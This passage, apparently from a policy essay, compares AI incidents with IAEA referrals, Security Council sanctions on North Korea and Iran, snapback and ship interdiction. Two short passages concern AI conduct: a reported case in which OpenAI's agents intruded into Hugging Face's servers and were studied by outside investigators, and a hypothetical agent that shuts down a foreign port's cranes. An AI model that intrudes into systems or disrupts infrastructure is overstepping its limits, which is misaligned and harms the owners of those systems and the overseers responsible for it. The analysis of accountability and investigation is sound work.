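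Two governments can agree on much of what happened and still disagree about whether it broke a rule. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused leading Chinese AI companies of distilling American models on a large scale and with malicious intent. Distillation means training one model on the output of another. Bessent called the term a polite word for stealing. According to Guancha, a Chinese news site, the Chinese embassy in Washington called the charge groundless and said distillation was common practice, including among American companies. More technical evidence would not settle this dispute, because no international rule defines when distillation becomes theft.

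### Access to the developer's records

The Hugging Face case shows how much an investigation can depend on the AI's developer. Hugging Face found the intrusion itself, but OpenAI traced it to OpenAI's agents. If OpenAI had not admitted this, Hugging Face would have known what happened to its servers but perhaps not who was responsible.

The outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research could then study the agents. Hugging Face's servers could show which commands reached them, but OpenAI held the agents' reasoning and their messages to each other, so the investigators needed its permission at every stage. OpenAI chose the week they examined, which did not include the earlier warning signs that Axios reported. The investigators could examine the agents' conduct in detail but were poorly placed to judge whether OpenAI should have prevented it.

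Their report is still better evidence than a statement from OpenAI alone would have been, because people outside the company read the records and put their names to the result. The closest comparison in Syria is the Douma visit, where investigators also depended on a party to the dispute to let them in. OpenAI was far more helpful than Syria, but no rule would have required a less cooperative developer to let METR in.

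A foreign government would have had trouble getting the same access. Australia could have asked the US Justice Department for OpenAI's records under a treaty on mutual legal assistance, but such requests serve criminal cases, and the Australian police had not opened one over the Medicare portal. The process is also slow. An American review in 2013 found that foreign requests for internet records took about ten months on average. An agreement in force since 2024 lets the Australian authorities send some orders directly to American companies. But those orders may not target Americans or companies incorporated in the United States, so the agreement would probably not cover OpenAI's records of its own tests.

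The EU has more power over companies that sell AI in its market. Since August 2026, its AI Office has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, examine the models, including their source code, and fine developers that refuse. Like the EU's reporting rules, these powers are weakest for models not yet on the European market. Britain's AI Security Institute tests some models before release, by agreement with the companies. Its staff know the models well, but these agreements to test do not give them a right to read the records of an incident.

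Access would be harder still if the developer were Chinese. China's Data Security Law of 2021 bars companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or police without official approval. A Western government would have to ask the Chinese government for the records, much as a Chinese investigator would have to ask the US government for an American company's. Neither the Chinese nor the US government is likely to let the other's officials read the internal records of its most advanced developers. Investigators from a third country acceptable to both would have a better chance, but they would still need the developer's government to order the company to open its files.

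If that government refused, the injured state might still persuade a court. In the Corfu Channel case, the International Court of Justice recognised that a state often cannot get direct proof of what happens on another's territory, and allowed the victim to rely more freely on circumstantial evidence, provided it left no reasonable doubt. Norland, the invented state with the stalled port, could use this argument if P withheld the developer's logs, as long as P had accepted the court's jurisdiction. Traces on the port's computers might be enough to convince the judges that the agent came from P, but would be much less likely to show whether anyone had told it to stop the cranes.

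## Referral: taking a case to the Security Council

Of the five permanent members, only the United Kingdom accepts the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice in advance, with exceptions. A state with evidence against one of the other four can rarely be sure that a court will hear it, so it may have to take the case to the Security Council. Any UN member can do this alone, but the accused government will reply that its accuser has an interest in the outcome. A referral is harder to dismiss when it comes from a treaty body whose inspectors have investigated the case and whose members have voted on it. The IAEA has made the best-known referrals of this kind.

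### From an inspector's report to the Council

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognises only five nuclear-weapon states, which are also the five permanent members. Article III requires all its other members to accept IAEA safeguards, as the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2019) explains. Each declares its nuclear material, and inspectors check the declaration. Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute, the agency's founding treaty, sets out what happens if they find something wrong:

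1. The inspectors report any non-compliance to the Director General.
2. The Director General passes the report to the Board of Governors, which consists of 35 member states.
3. The Board decides whether non-compliance has occurred.
4. If it has, the Board calls on the state to remedy it "forthwith".
5. The Board reports the non-compliance to all IAEA members, the Security Council and the General Assembly.
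6. If the state does not put things right within a reasonable time, the Board may cut off the agency's assistance and ask for the return of material and equipment. The agency may also suspend the state's rights as a member.

The Board makes a finding by a simple majority of the members present and voting. Abstentions do not count, and no state has a veto.

The Board can also take a case to the Council without finding a breach. The standard safeguards agreement allows this if the agency cannot verify that no nuclear material has been diverted to weapons. The Statute also requires the agency to notify the Council of any questions "within the competence of the Security Council" that arise from its work (text reproduced by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2016).

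### A legal duty without a deadline

The Statute says that inspectors, the Director General and the Board "shall" each carry out their steps in a referral. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* therefore describes the procedure as automatic in theory, and New Paradigms Forum's *More Iranian Safeguards Violations* stresses that the Board must report. But the Statute does not define non-compliance or set a date for the report. According to *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance*, the Board may take the later steps together or one after another. Governments on the Board can therefore delay the finding of non-compliance, or make the finding and delay the report.

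The IAEA Board has treated similar conduct differently. In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium, some of it to 77 per cent, and had separated a little plutonium in 1982. The Board expressed serious concern but made no finding of non-compliance. The small quantities and South Korea's cooperation were good reasons for leniency, but its alliance with the United States probably also helped.

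A government may also vote for reasons that have little to do with the evidence. In September 2005 India voted to find Iran in non-compliance. Two months earlier the United States had promised India cooperation on civil nuclear energy, and American legislators had warned that siding with Iran could block the deal.

Delaying a referral can be sensible as well as partisan. A government has more reason to bargain while it fears a referral than after one has happened. It may also retaliate against a referral by restricting the inspectors, which leaves the agency knowing less than before. But if the Board never carries out the threat, the accused state will learn to ignore it.

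### The record since 1991

A study by the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation counted six cases of safeguards non-compliance up to 2022 (VCDNP 2022). Five of the six countries appear below, North Korea and Iran twice each. The sixth was Romania, whose new government asked the agency in 1992 to look into plutonium work done under the old dictatorship.

| Case | Board decision (for, against, abstaining) | United States, China and Russia | What the Council did | Time from the Board's report |
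|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, July 1991 | Finding and report adopted | All three voted for the Council's resolution | Condemned the breach and demanded full disclosure | 28 days |
| North Korea, April 1993 | 28-2-4 | US and Russia for, China against | Urged North Korea to comply, without sanctions; China abstained | 40 days |
| North Korea, February 2003 | 31-0-2 | US and China for, Russia abstained | Nothing until a resolution after missile launches in July 2006 | 3 years and 5 months |
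| Libya, March 2004 | Adopted without a vote | All three agreed | Praised Libya for giving up its weapons programmes | 43 days |
| Iran, February 2006 | 27-3-5 | All three for | Statement in March, demand in July, sanctions in December | 53 days to the statement, 322 to the sanctions |
| Syria, June 2011 | 17-6-11 | US for, China and Russia against | Discussed the case in private | No measures |
| Iran, September 2026 | 23-3-8 | US for, China and Russia against | Held a public meeting in October | 48 days to the meeting, no measures by late November |

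The Council moved fastest against Iraq, which had just lost a war and was already under sanctions. It also dealt quickly with Libya, which had secretly bought centrifuges and a bomb design but then confessed and handed them over. The Board reported Libya for information only and commended its cooperation.

Israel bombed a building in Syria in 2007, and almost four years later the Board concluded that it had very likely been an undeclared reactor. Russia and China argued that a building that no longer existed could not threaten international peace. That is a reasonable argument about urgency, but it would let a state escape consequences because someone else had destroyed the evidence.

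China's vote on the IAEA Board has not reliably predicted how it would act in the Security Council. It opposed reporting North Korea to the Council in 1993 but then let a mild resolution pass, and in 2003 it voted to report North Korea but then resisted any Council response.

### North Korea in 2003

After the 1993 referral, the United States negotiated with North Korea directly. Under a 1994 agreement, North Korea froze its plutonium production at Yongbyon in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. The agreement broke down in late 2002, when the United States accused North Korea of having a secret uranium enrichment programme and the oil shipments stopped. North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors at the end of December.

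On 6 January 2003 the IAEA Board gave North Korea another chance to readmit inspectors. Four days later North Korea announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 12 February the Board declared the country in "further non-compliance" and reported it to the Security Council. No member voted against, and only Russia and Cuba abstained.

The near-unanimous vote had little effect in the Security Council. Russia thought the referral was premature. China had supported it but thought Council pressure would make a settlement harder to reach. North Korea had said it would regard sanctions as a declaration of war. Council members discussed the matter in private on 9 April and expressed concern, but did not issue a statement.

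The United States shared responsibility for this with China and Russia. It had invaded Iraq three weeks earlier and did not want a second crisis. It also needed China's help to bring North Korea into negotiations, and American, Chinese and North Korean officials met in Beijing later that month. The Six-Party Talks followed in August, and the Council left the matter to those talks.

North Korea said that it had reprocessed about 8,000 spent fuel rods, which would have given it enough plutonium for several bombs. The Council took no measures until North Korea launched seven missiles in July 2006. Japan proposed a resolution under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, and China threatened to veto it. On 15 July, the Council unanimously passed a text that left out the reference to Chapter VII but told states to stop missile-related trade with North Korea. It imposed the first sanctions on North Korea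 under Chapter VII on 14 October, five days after the country's first nuclear test.

The Council finally acted in response to North Korea's missile and nuclear tests rather than the IAEA's report. Earlier sanctions might not have stopped the plutonium work, because North Korea traded little and China would have had to enforce them. But the Council did not even make a formal demand while North Korea was turning the fuel rods into weapons material.

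### Iran from 2003 to 2006

In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed two secret nuclear sites, including an enrichment plant under construction at Natanz. IAEA inspectors visited, and in September 2003 the agency's Board gave Iran until the end of October to account for its past activities. The United States wanted to refer the case to the Security Council, but France, Germany and the United Kingdom wanted to see what Iran would give up to avoid referral.

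Their foreign ministers went to Tehran on 21 October. Iran agreed to suspend enrichment, sign an agreement giving inspectors wider access and answer the IAEA's questions. In return, the three governments would try to keep the matter at the IAEA in Vienna. The next month the Director General reported that Iran had hidden enrichment and plutonium work for up to 18 years, though he had found no evidence so far that it was part of a weapons programme. The Board deplored the concealment but made no finding of non-compliance.

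Iran and the Europeans soon disagreed about what the suspension covered and negotiated a fuller one in Paris in November 2004. It lasted until August 2005, when Iran rejected a European offer that would have required it to give up making nuclear fuel, and restarted its uranium conversion plant at Isfahan.

On 24 September 2005 the Board found Iran in non-compliance by 22 votes to one, with 12 abstentions. Venezuela voted against, and Russia and China abstained. The finding rested on breaches described in the report of November 2003. The Board had known about them for 22 months and made the finding only after the European talks had failed. It still put off reporting Iran to the Security Council.

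Iran broke the IAEA's seals at Natanz in January 2006 and prepared to resume enrichment. When the foreign ministers of Germany and the Security Council's five permanent members met in London on 30 January, Russia and China agreed that the IAEA's Board should report Iran to the Council, on condition that the Council wait until March before acting on the report. The Board voted 27 to three for the report on 4 February, and Iran stopped allowing the wider inspections it had accepted in 2003.

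The Council then escalated its response in stages. On 29 March it issued a statement, agreed by all members, that called on Iran to suspend enrichment. The six governments offered Iran trade and nuclear technology in June. When Iran did not accept, the Council made suspension compulsory on 31 July and gave Iran a month to comply. Only Qatar voted against. On 23 December the Council unanimously imposed the first sanctions, which banned trade in certain nuclear and missile goods and froze the assets of named people and companies. Russia had secured an exemption for the reactor it was building at Bushehr, and the drafters had dropped a compulsory travel ban.

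The European talks led to nearly two years of partial or full suspension. They also made the later votes easier to win, because Russia and China could see that Iran had refused a negotiated settlement. Neither the talks nor the referral settled what Iran had done, and the IAEA did not deliver its final assessment of Iran's possible past weapons work until December 2015, according to the Congressional Research Service.

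### Iran from 2025 to 2026

On 12 June 2025 the Board again found Iran in non-compliance. In the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the Board described Iran's failure since 2019 to explain uranium traces that inspectors had detected at undeclared sites. Nineteen states voted for the resolution, Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against it, and 11 states abstained, according to Chronicle India's *IAEA Finds Iran in Non-Compliance with Nuclear Obligations* (2025). Michigan Public's *Iran says it will create a new uranium enrichment facility* (2025) reports that Iran immediately announced another enrichment plant. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States later joined the attacks.

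The Board did not send its finding to the Council for almost 15 months. In November 2025 it voted 19 to three, with 12 abstentions, to ask Iran to account for its enriched uranium (JURIST, *International Atomic Energy Agency demands Iran disclose nuclear status*, 2025). Iran responded by cancelling an agreement on how inspections of the bombed sites would resume (Davenport, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, 2025). In June 2026 the Board repeated its demands by 21 votes to three, with 10 abstentions (JNS, *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran nuclear reporting*, 2026). Neither resolution referred the case to the Council, but Newsday noted that the second left the "timing and content" of a report open.

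The Board finally voted on 9 September 2026 to report Iran to the Security Council, by 23 to three with eight abstentions. China, Russia and Niger voted against. The Director General was to send the Council the new resolution, the two earlier findings and his latest report, according to bne IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026).

The United States, France, Germany and the United Kingdom, which had proposed the resolution, called reporting a "mandatory obligation" in a joint speech, published as the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). They then listed the meetings at which the Board had put it off. It makes more sense to read the Statute as requiring a report but letting the Board decide when to make it. If the Statute required a prompt report, the Board had been breaking its own rules since June 2025 with the consent of these four governments.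 They defended the delay as a chance for Iran to change course, but said that more than a year of patience had not improved its cooperation.

Iran replied that it could not safely admit inspectors to sites that had been bombed and might be bombed again. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) quotes a joint statement by Iran, China and Russia that the referral "lacks a legal basis". The bombing explains part of the loss of access. It also made it easy for Iran to accuse the United States of hypocrisy for both attacking the sites and sponsoring the resolution. But the June 2025 finding came before the attacks and concerned older traces, as Al-Monitor (2026) pointed out. Damage to some sites also does not explain why inspectors could not visit undamaged ones.

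Few people expected the referral to produce new measures. Gulf News' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council* quoted Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a conflict-prevention organisation, who called it "an exercise in futility" because Russia and China could block any action by the Council. Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* reported that, eight days after the Board's vote, the two countries vetoed an extension for the experts who monitored the existing sanctions on Iran.

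They could not prevent a meeting, and on 27 October the Council adopted its agenda by 11 votes to two, with Pakistan and Somalia abstaining (News' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access*, 2026). Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, asked Iran for access to its nuclear material, including 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Iran's ambassador accused the Council of shielding the aggressor and criticising the victim (NDTV's *UN Nuclear Watchdog Chief Urges Iran To Grant Access*).

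The Council had already split the same way over a meeting on Iran in June, before the referral. The Board's report gave the Council a formal finding but changed no votes on whether to discuss it. At the June meeting, Liberia's representative warned against letting "procedural disagreement" become "a substitute for action", according to the United Nations. On 19 November the four Western governments were back in Vienna, accusing Iran of "stonewalling" the inspectors (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*).

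### Two epidemics without a violation

The Council took up Ebola in 2014 and COVID-19 in 2020 without anyone having referred a breach to it, and the two cases went very differently.

The WHO declared the Ebola epidemic in West Africa an international emergency on 8 August 2014. Three weeks later the presidents of Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone, the worst-affected countries, asked the UN for help. On 18 September the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 2177, which some 130 states co-sponsored. The resolution determined that the extent of the outbreak was a threat to international peace and security. But it imposed no penalties, and asked instead for doctors, supplies and open borders.

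The WHO described COVID-19 as a pandemic on 11 March 2020. China held the Council's presidency that month and did not schedule a meeting because it regarded the disease as a public health issue, not a security one. American diplomats wanted any text to say that the virus had come from China, and China refused. On 23 March the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, appealed for a worldwide ceasefire so that health workers could reach people in war zones. France and Tunisia drafted resolutions to support his appeal.

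The dispute then shifted to the WHO. In April President Trump suspended American funding for the organisation, which he accused of favouring China. China wanted the resolution to support the WHO, and the United States would not accept a text that named it. In early May the drafters tried the phrase "specialized health agencies" instead. Diplomats believed both sides had agreed, but the United States rejected the compromise the next day.

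The Council adopted Resolution 2532 unanimously on 1 July, 112 days after the WHO called the outbreak a pandemic and 100 days after Guterres's appeal. It demanded a ceasefire in the conflicts on the Council's agenda and called for a humanitarian pause of at least 90 days. The text referred to the WHO only indirectly, by citing a General Assembly resolution of 2 April that named it.

The Council took 41 days to act on Ebola after the WHO declared an international emergency, and 153 days to act on COVID-19 after the declaration of 30 January 2020. But in both cases it acted about six months after the WHO first learned of the outbreak or announced it. Most of the delay in 2014 came before the WHO declared an emergency, while in 2020 the WHO declared one quickly and the delay was in the Council.

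The permanent members could agree on Ebola partly because the affected governments wanted the Council's help and nobody was accusing a major power of causing the outbreak. With COVID-19, even a request for a ceasefire led to an argument about blame. The members might agree on an AI incident if several governments wanted help and the system's origin were unknown or unimportant. If the developer were American or Chinese, an argument over how to describe the incident could easily delay even a resolution that required nothing of either country.

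### What an AI referral would lack

After its port was shut down, Norland could ask the Council for help or accuse P, the developer's home state. But it could not get a referral like the IAEA's, because there is no agreed rule that P could have broken, no body to find a violation, and no inspectors to supply evidence.

The IAEA compares what a state did with what it promised to do. Iran had promised to declare its nuclear material, so unexplained uranium at an undeclared site was evidence of a breach whether or not Iran was building a bomb. No treaty sets out what a government must do about AI agents built on its territory. P could admit that its company's agent stopped the cranes and still deny that P had done anything wrong. The EU's AI Act would not solve this problem, because the duties it places on developers bind companies rather than states.

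Even with such a rule, some organisation would have to decide whether P had broken it. The UN's new Global Mechanism on cyber security works by consensus, so P could block a finding against itself. The IAEA's Board could act against Iran because it decides by majority. Under a consensus rule, Russia or China alone could have stopped every Board resolution against Iran in 2025 and 2026.

Inspectors would be needed before an incident as well as after it, because a developer's logs can disappear in seconds, whereas uranium particles can remain in a building for years after someone has tried to clean it. A right of access would also make refusal useful as evidence. When Iran keeps inspectors out, the agency can report the refusal as a failure to meet Iran's obligations. If P refused to let Norland see the developer's records, it would look suspicious but would break no agreement.

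The five permanent members do not have to accept the safeguards that bind other states, and the IAEA has never reported one of the five to the Council for a breach. The nuclear record therefore also lacks the precedent that matters most for AI, because the leading AI developers are in the United States and China. Both countries can veto Council action against themselves, whereas Iran and Syria needed a friendly permanent member to protect them.

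## Enforcement: acting through the Council or without it

The Security Council discussed Iran in October 2026 but took no measures. When the Council does not act, governments that want to penalise a state have to act through their own laws, their allies or their armed forces. All five permanent members sometimes do this. They disagree about which measures need the Council's approval, and most of them read the rules more strictly when they are the target.

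### The legal basis for each measure

*Council sanctions* have the firmest legal basis, because Article 25 of the UN Charter obliges every member state to carry them out. The Council usually creates a committee of all fifteen members to run each set of sanctions, and often a panel of experts to report violations. The committees decide by consensus, so any one member can keep a person or company off the sanctions list.

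*National sanctions* are a government's own bans on trade, travel or finance, and *export controls* limit what its companies may sell abroad. This category also includes EU sanctions that the Security Council has not ordered. Governments usually justify these measures by saying that no general rule obliges states to trade with each other. In the Nicaragua case of 1986, the International Court of Justice did not regard an American trade embargo as unlawful intervention, though it found that the embargo broke a treaty of friendship between the two countries. *Secondary sanctions*, which penalise foreign companies for dealing with the target, are more controversial. The United States uses them widely, and since 1996 the EU has forbidden its companies to obey some of them.

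*Interdiction* is harder to justify at sea than in port. On the high seas, normally only the state whose flag a ship flies has authority over it. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea lets warships board a ship without that state's consent in a few cases, such as when the ship is suspected of piracy or of having no nationality, but carrying weapons is not one of them.

A *countermeasure* is an act that would normally break an obligation but is lawful because the other state broke the law first. Freezing a foreign central bank's reserves is a common example. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles, a countermeasure must be proportionate, must aim to bring the other state back into compliance and may not involve force. The articles do not settle whether states that were not injured may also take countermeasures. Norland, the invented state with the stalled port, would have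 trouble justifying one. If P, the developer's home state, has broken no obligation, Norland may stop buying P's AI services but may not break a trade treaty to do so.

Force is lawful with the Council's authorisation or in self-defence under Article 51. The main dispute is about attacks that have not happened yet. Many governments accept self-defence against an imminent attack. Few accept *preventive* force against a danger that may arise later, such as a reactor that could produce plutonium in several years.

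| Measure without a Council mandate | United States | United Kingdom and France | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National sanctions | Uses them widely, including secondary sanctions | Use them, France through the EU | Rejects them in principle, but passed its own sanctions law in 2021 | Rejects them in principle, but has banned Western food imports since 2014 |
| Export controls | Uses them, including on AI chips | Use them | Objects to the American chip controls, but restricts its own rare-earth exports | Objects to controls aimed at it |
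| Interdiction by a coalition | Accepts it and leads the main coalition | Accept it | Rejects it | Joined the main coalition in 2004, on condition that it keeps to the law |
| Countermeasures | Accepts them | Accept them, but France rejects collective ones in cyberspace | Is wary of them, especially in cyberspace | Opposed confirming them for cyberspace in UN talks in 2017 |
| Force before an attack | Accepts it, with a broad idea of what is imminent | Accept it only if an attack is imminent | Wants the Council to judge whether a threat is urgent | Condemns it in others, but invoked self-defence when it invaded Ukraine |

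India's policy is to recognise only UN sanctions, yet in 2019 it stopped buying Iranian oil when the United States threatened its refiners with secondary sanctions. A government can therefore comply with a measure that it does not recognise in law.

### North Korea after 2006

From October 2006 to December 2017, all five permanent members voted for every new round of UN sanctions on North Korea. The first rounds concentrated on weapons, luxury goods and the people who ran the nuclear programme. After two nuclear tests in 2016 and another in 2017, the Council targeted the wider economy. It banned North Korea's exports of coal, seafood and textiles, limited its oil imports, and told all states to send North Korean workers home by December 2019. North Korea's official exports fell by about nine-tenths between 2016 and 2018, which could not have happened without the cooperation of China, its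 main customer.

In its December 2017 resolution, the Council also promised to cut North Korea's oil supply further if the country launched another intercontinental missile. North Korea launched one in March 2022. On 26 May the United States proposed lowering the yearly limit on crude oil from four million barrels to three million, along with other measures. Thirteen members voted in favour, but China and Russia vetoed the draft, the first time either had vetoed sanctions on North Korea. They said that more sanctions would worsen tensions and hurt ordinary people, and that the United States had offered nothing in return when North Korea stopped its major tests in 2018. They had a point about the missed opportunity, but both had voted in 2017 for the promise they now refused to keep.

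On 28 March 2024, Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored UN sanctions on North Korea. China abstained (tportal, *UN oformio poseban međunarodni tim za praćenje sankcija Sjevernoj Koreji, Pyongyang bijesan*). Russia had wanted to set an end date for the sanctions themselves. It was also using North Korean shells and missiles in Ukraine, in breach of an arms embargo it had voted for, and the panel was reporting on the trade.

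The sanctions have no end date, so they are still in force. The Council would have to vote to lift them, and the United States could veto the resolution. The panel that monitored them needed a new mandate every year. A permanent member that changes its mind about a set of sanctions can therefore end the monitoring by vetoing the renewal, even though it cannot repeal the sanctions alone.

In October 2024 eleven states formed a replacement outside the UN, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT). Its members are the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Australia and New Zealand. The UN panel had included Chinese and Russian experts, but the new team consists entirely of the United States and its partners. MSMT's *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026), dated 16 September, states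 that the team relied on its members' own information and on public sources, and could not independently verify everything in the media reports it used. The team gave 35 countries advance notice so that they could respond before publication.

The *Joint Statement of the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team*, published by the British foreign ministry (FCDO), estimates that between 35,600 and 101,280 North Koreans still work abroad in at least 17 countries and earned between $450 million and $800 million in 2025. It puts 20,000 to 70,000 of the workers in China and 15,000 to 30,000 in Russia, some of them in factories that make military drones. By both the low and high estimates, more than 98 per cent of the workers are in China and Russia, which can each veto any Council response.

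North Korea accused the team of fabricating the report and presenting normal economic cooperation as illegal, according to Khaleej Times' *North Korea rejects sanctions pressure, vows to defend ties with other countries* (2026). The team's members have also added their own penalties. On 12 October the EU sanctioned North Koreans and Russian companies as part of its largest package so far, which lists 1,569 people and organisations, most of them connected with Russia's arms industry. Reddy's *EU sanctions North Korean, Russian targets for supporting DPRK weapons programs* (2026) reports that the EU accused these North Koreans and Russian companies of contributing to North Korea's weapons programmes. Later that month the eleven states and the EU promised to keep enforcing the UN sanctions, which Pyongyang called a "strategic failure", according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination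 statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026).

Sanctions of this kind can hurt a company that needs Western banks or customers. They have much less effect on a Russian drone factory already under sanctions or a Chinese workshop that sells only in China.

### Stopping ships

In December 2002 a Spanish warship stopped the *So San*, a freighter on its way from North Korea to Yemen, and found fifteen Scud missiles under a cargo of cement. The Spanish could lawfully board because the ship was not flying a flag and its nationality was unclear. But no law prohibited North Korea from selling the missiles or Yemen from buying them, so the United States, which had asked for the search, let the ship go.

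President George W. Bush announced the Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI) five months later. It is a set of commitments with no treaty or headquarters. Eleven states agreed on its principles in September 2003, and more than 100 now support it. They commit to searching ships in their own ports and waters if they have good reason to suspect a cargo of weapons of mass destruction or related equipment, boarding ships that fly their own flags, and considering letting other members board them. The United States has also signed boarding agreements with Panama, Liberia and other countries where many of the world's merchant ships are registered. If an American officer asks Panama for permission to board and Panama does not reply within a few hours, the officer may go ahead.

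The PSI gives its members no new right to stop a foreign ship on the high seas. If a North Korean ship carries missiles under its own flag and never enters a member's port, the members have no more authority over it than they had before the PSI.

China has stayed out of the PSI. It says it shares the aim of stopping proliferation but fears that members' interdictions will go beyond international law, and it prefers dialogue and action through the UN. China had the drafters of Resolution 1540, which the Council adopted in 2004, remove a reference to interdiction. The resolution obliges states to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists and other private groups. China voted for the North Korea sanctions of October 2006 but said it did not approve of the inspections they called for. The published PSI principles address part of China's objection because they call on members to act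 within the law, but they don't address the objection that a coalition chooses its own targets. Members have concentrated on North Korea and Iran, and nobody expects them to search a shipment to Israel, which has nuclear weapons but never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

China's absence also limits what the coalition can do in practice. Most of North Korea's trade crosses the Chinese border or goes through Chinese ports, where no PSI member can search it. Interdiction would work even less well for AI, because it could stop a shipment of advanced chips but not the transfer of a model over the internet.

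### Snapback step by step

The 2015 nuclear deal limited Iran's nuclear programme in return for relief from UN sanctions. Iran concluded it with the five permanent members and Germany, and the Council endorsed it in Resolution 2231. The Western governments worried that if Iran later cheated, Russia or China would veto new sanctions. The negotiators therefore reversed the usual rule, so that the sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025), published the day before the first vote under this procedure, sets out the steps:

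1. A participant that sees "significant non-performance" may take the matter to the deal's Joint Commission, whose dispute procedure has up to 35 days to resolve it.
2. If the dispute remains, the participant may notify the Security Council. This starts a period of 30 days.
3. If no Council member has proposed a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted within ten days, the Council's president must do so.
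4. If the Council has not adopted such a resolution by the end of the 30 days, the old sanctions return automatically.

At the last step, Iran's supporters need nine votes and no veto. A single Western permanent member can defeat them.

The United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its own sanctions, and Iran began to exceed the deal's limits the following year. In August 2020 the United States tried to trigger snapback. Most Council members ignored the attempt because they thought a state that had left the deal could no longer use its procedures.

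France, Germany and the United Kingdom had stayed in the nuclear deal with Iran. On 28 August 2025 they notified the Council that Iran had more than 8,400 kilograms of enriched uranium, over 40 times the deal's limit, and that part of it, enriched to 60 per cent, was unaccounted for. They offered to extend the deal if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for the uranium and resumed talks with the United States. In early September Iran and the IAEA agreed on inspection procedures without deadlines, but the three governments did not think this met their conditions.

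South Korea, which held the Council's presidency, then had to propose keeping the sanctions lifted. The draft failed on 19 September by four votes to nine, with two abstentions. Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted for it, and South Korea itself abstained. A week later, China and Russia proposed extending the deal for six months to leave time for diplomacy. France's delegate said his country would oppose this unless Iran agreed to substantive negotiations, according to the UN's summary of the meeting. The proposal failed by the same count, and the sanctions returned on the evening of 27 September, New York time.

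### The dispute over whether the sanctions exist

Russia's representative had said the day before, "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback." Russia, China and Iran make three main arguments. First, the three European governments could not use the deal's remedies because they had broken it themselves by failing to deliver the promised economic benefits and keeping some sanctions too long. Second, the Europeans had skipped the Joint Commission's dispute procedure. Third, Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025, ending the Council's involvement with Iran's nuclear programme.

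According to the UN's account of the 19 September meeting, the British representative replied that the resolution required only that a participant give notification of what it believed was significant non-performance. The Europeans had also started the dispute procedure in January 2020 but later suspended it. At a Council meeting in June 2026, France again relied on the resolution's wording and on the Council's rejection of the September draft, according to a UN transcript.

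The first argument has some legal support. In 1971 the International Court of Justice said that a party that does not fulfil its obligations cannot keep the rights that come with them. But this counts much more against the United States, which left the deal, than against the Europeans, who stayed in it. Their failure to protect trade with Iran was mostly due to American sanctions. The third argument depends on the others, because if the snapback was valid, it was complete three weeks before the expiry date. The Europeans seem to me to have the better case on the text, and the UN Secretariat has acted on their view. It restored the sanctions list and the committee's website, according to the United Nations. No court has ruled on this, and Russia and China continue to reject the sanctions.

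### How the powers have applied them since

The EU reimposed its own matching restrictions two days after the snapback. At the UN, the returned sanctions have hardly worked. Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) describes the sanctions committee as blocked. In March 2026 China and Russia held up the Council's programme for the month because it included a briefing on the committee's work. The United States held the meeting anyway after winning a procedural vote by 11 to two, with Pakistan and Somalia abstaining. In April China and Russia opposed updating the sanctions list and rejected the experts the Secretariat had proposed for the monitoring panel, who numbered eight according to diplomats cited in The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026).

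The dispute has also affected sanctions on other countries. Members choose the heads of all the Council's committees together, and by mid-September they had still not made the 2026 appointments because they could not agree on Iran. In March, Pakistan's delegate suggested that the Council handle Iran separately, the UN reported.

A new push to reactivate the sanctions committee came the day after the IAEA's Board reported Iran to the Council, and Russia and China opposed it (Massoud, 2026, *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*). A week later they vetoed the American draft to extend the expert panel. China's representative called the American attacks on Iran the "root of the current crisis", as quoted by the Iranian agency Mehr in *Russia, China veto US resolution about Iran sanctions*. The panel's mandate ended on 26 September. The committee still formally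 exists because it has no fixed term (The Citizen, *UN faces contentious Iran nuclear vote ahead of General Assembly*).

The American representative said after the vote that the panel would have exposed Iran's prohibited defence cooperation with its partners. According to a VOA editorial that gives the US government's view, another American ambassador has accused Russia of repeatedly buying short-range ballistic missiles from Iran and of supplying it with attack helicopters in January 2026, both in breach of the reimposed sanctions. If the accusation is correct, Russia is doing what it says the law allows. On 2 December 2026 Iran again wrote to the UN that resolution 2231 had expired and that the Secretary-General had no mandate to report on it (Tehran Times' *Iran rejects UN Sec. Gen.’s report on expired resolution 2231*).

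The Council can still agree on sanctions. On 12 November 2026 it unanimously renewed its sanctions on the Houthis, the Iran-backed movement that controls much of Yemen, and called for limits on parts for their drones and missiles, according to Gulf News' *UN Security Council renews sanctions on Yemen’s Houthis*. The Houthis had been attacking Saudi Arabia and ships in the Red Sea. They are an armed group without a seat at the UN, and China and Russia have good relations with Saudi Arabia.

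Snapback removed the veto from the decision to restore sanctions, but not from later decisions about monitoring, and the committee's consensus rule gave opponents another way to block monitoring. A stronger version would have had to appoint the experts in advance, with a mandate that lasted as long as the sanctions. Russia and China probably would not have accepted this in 2015.

### Force without a mandate

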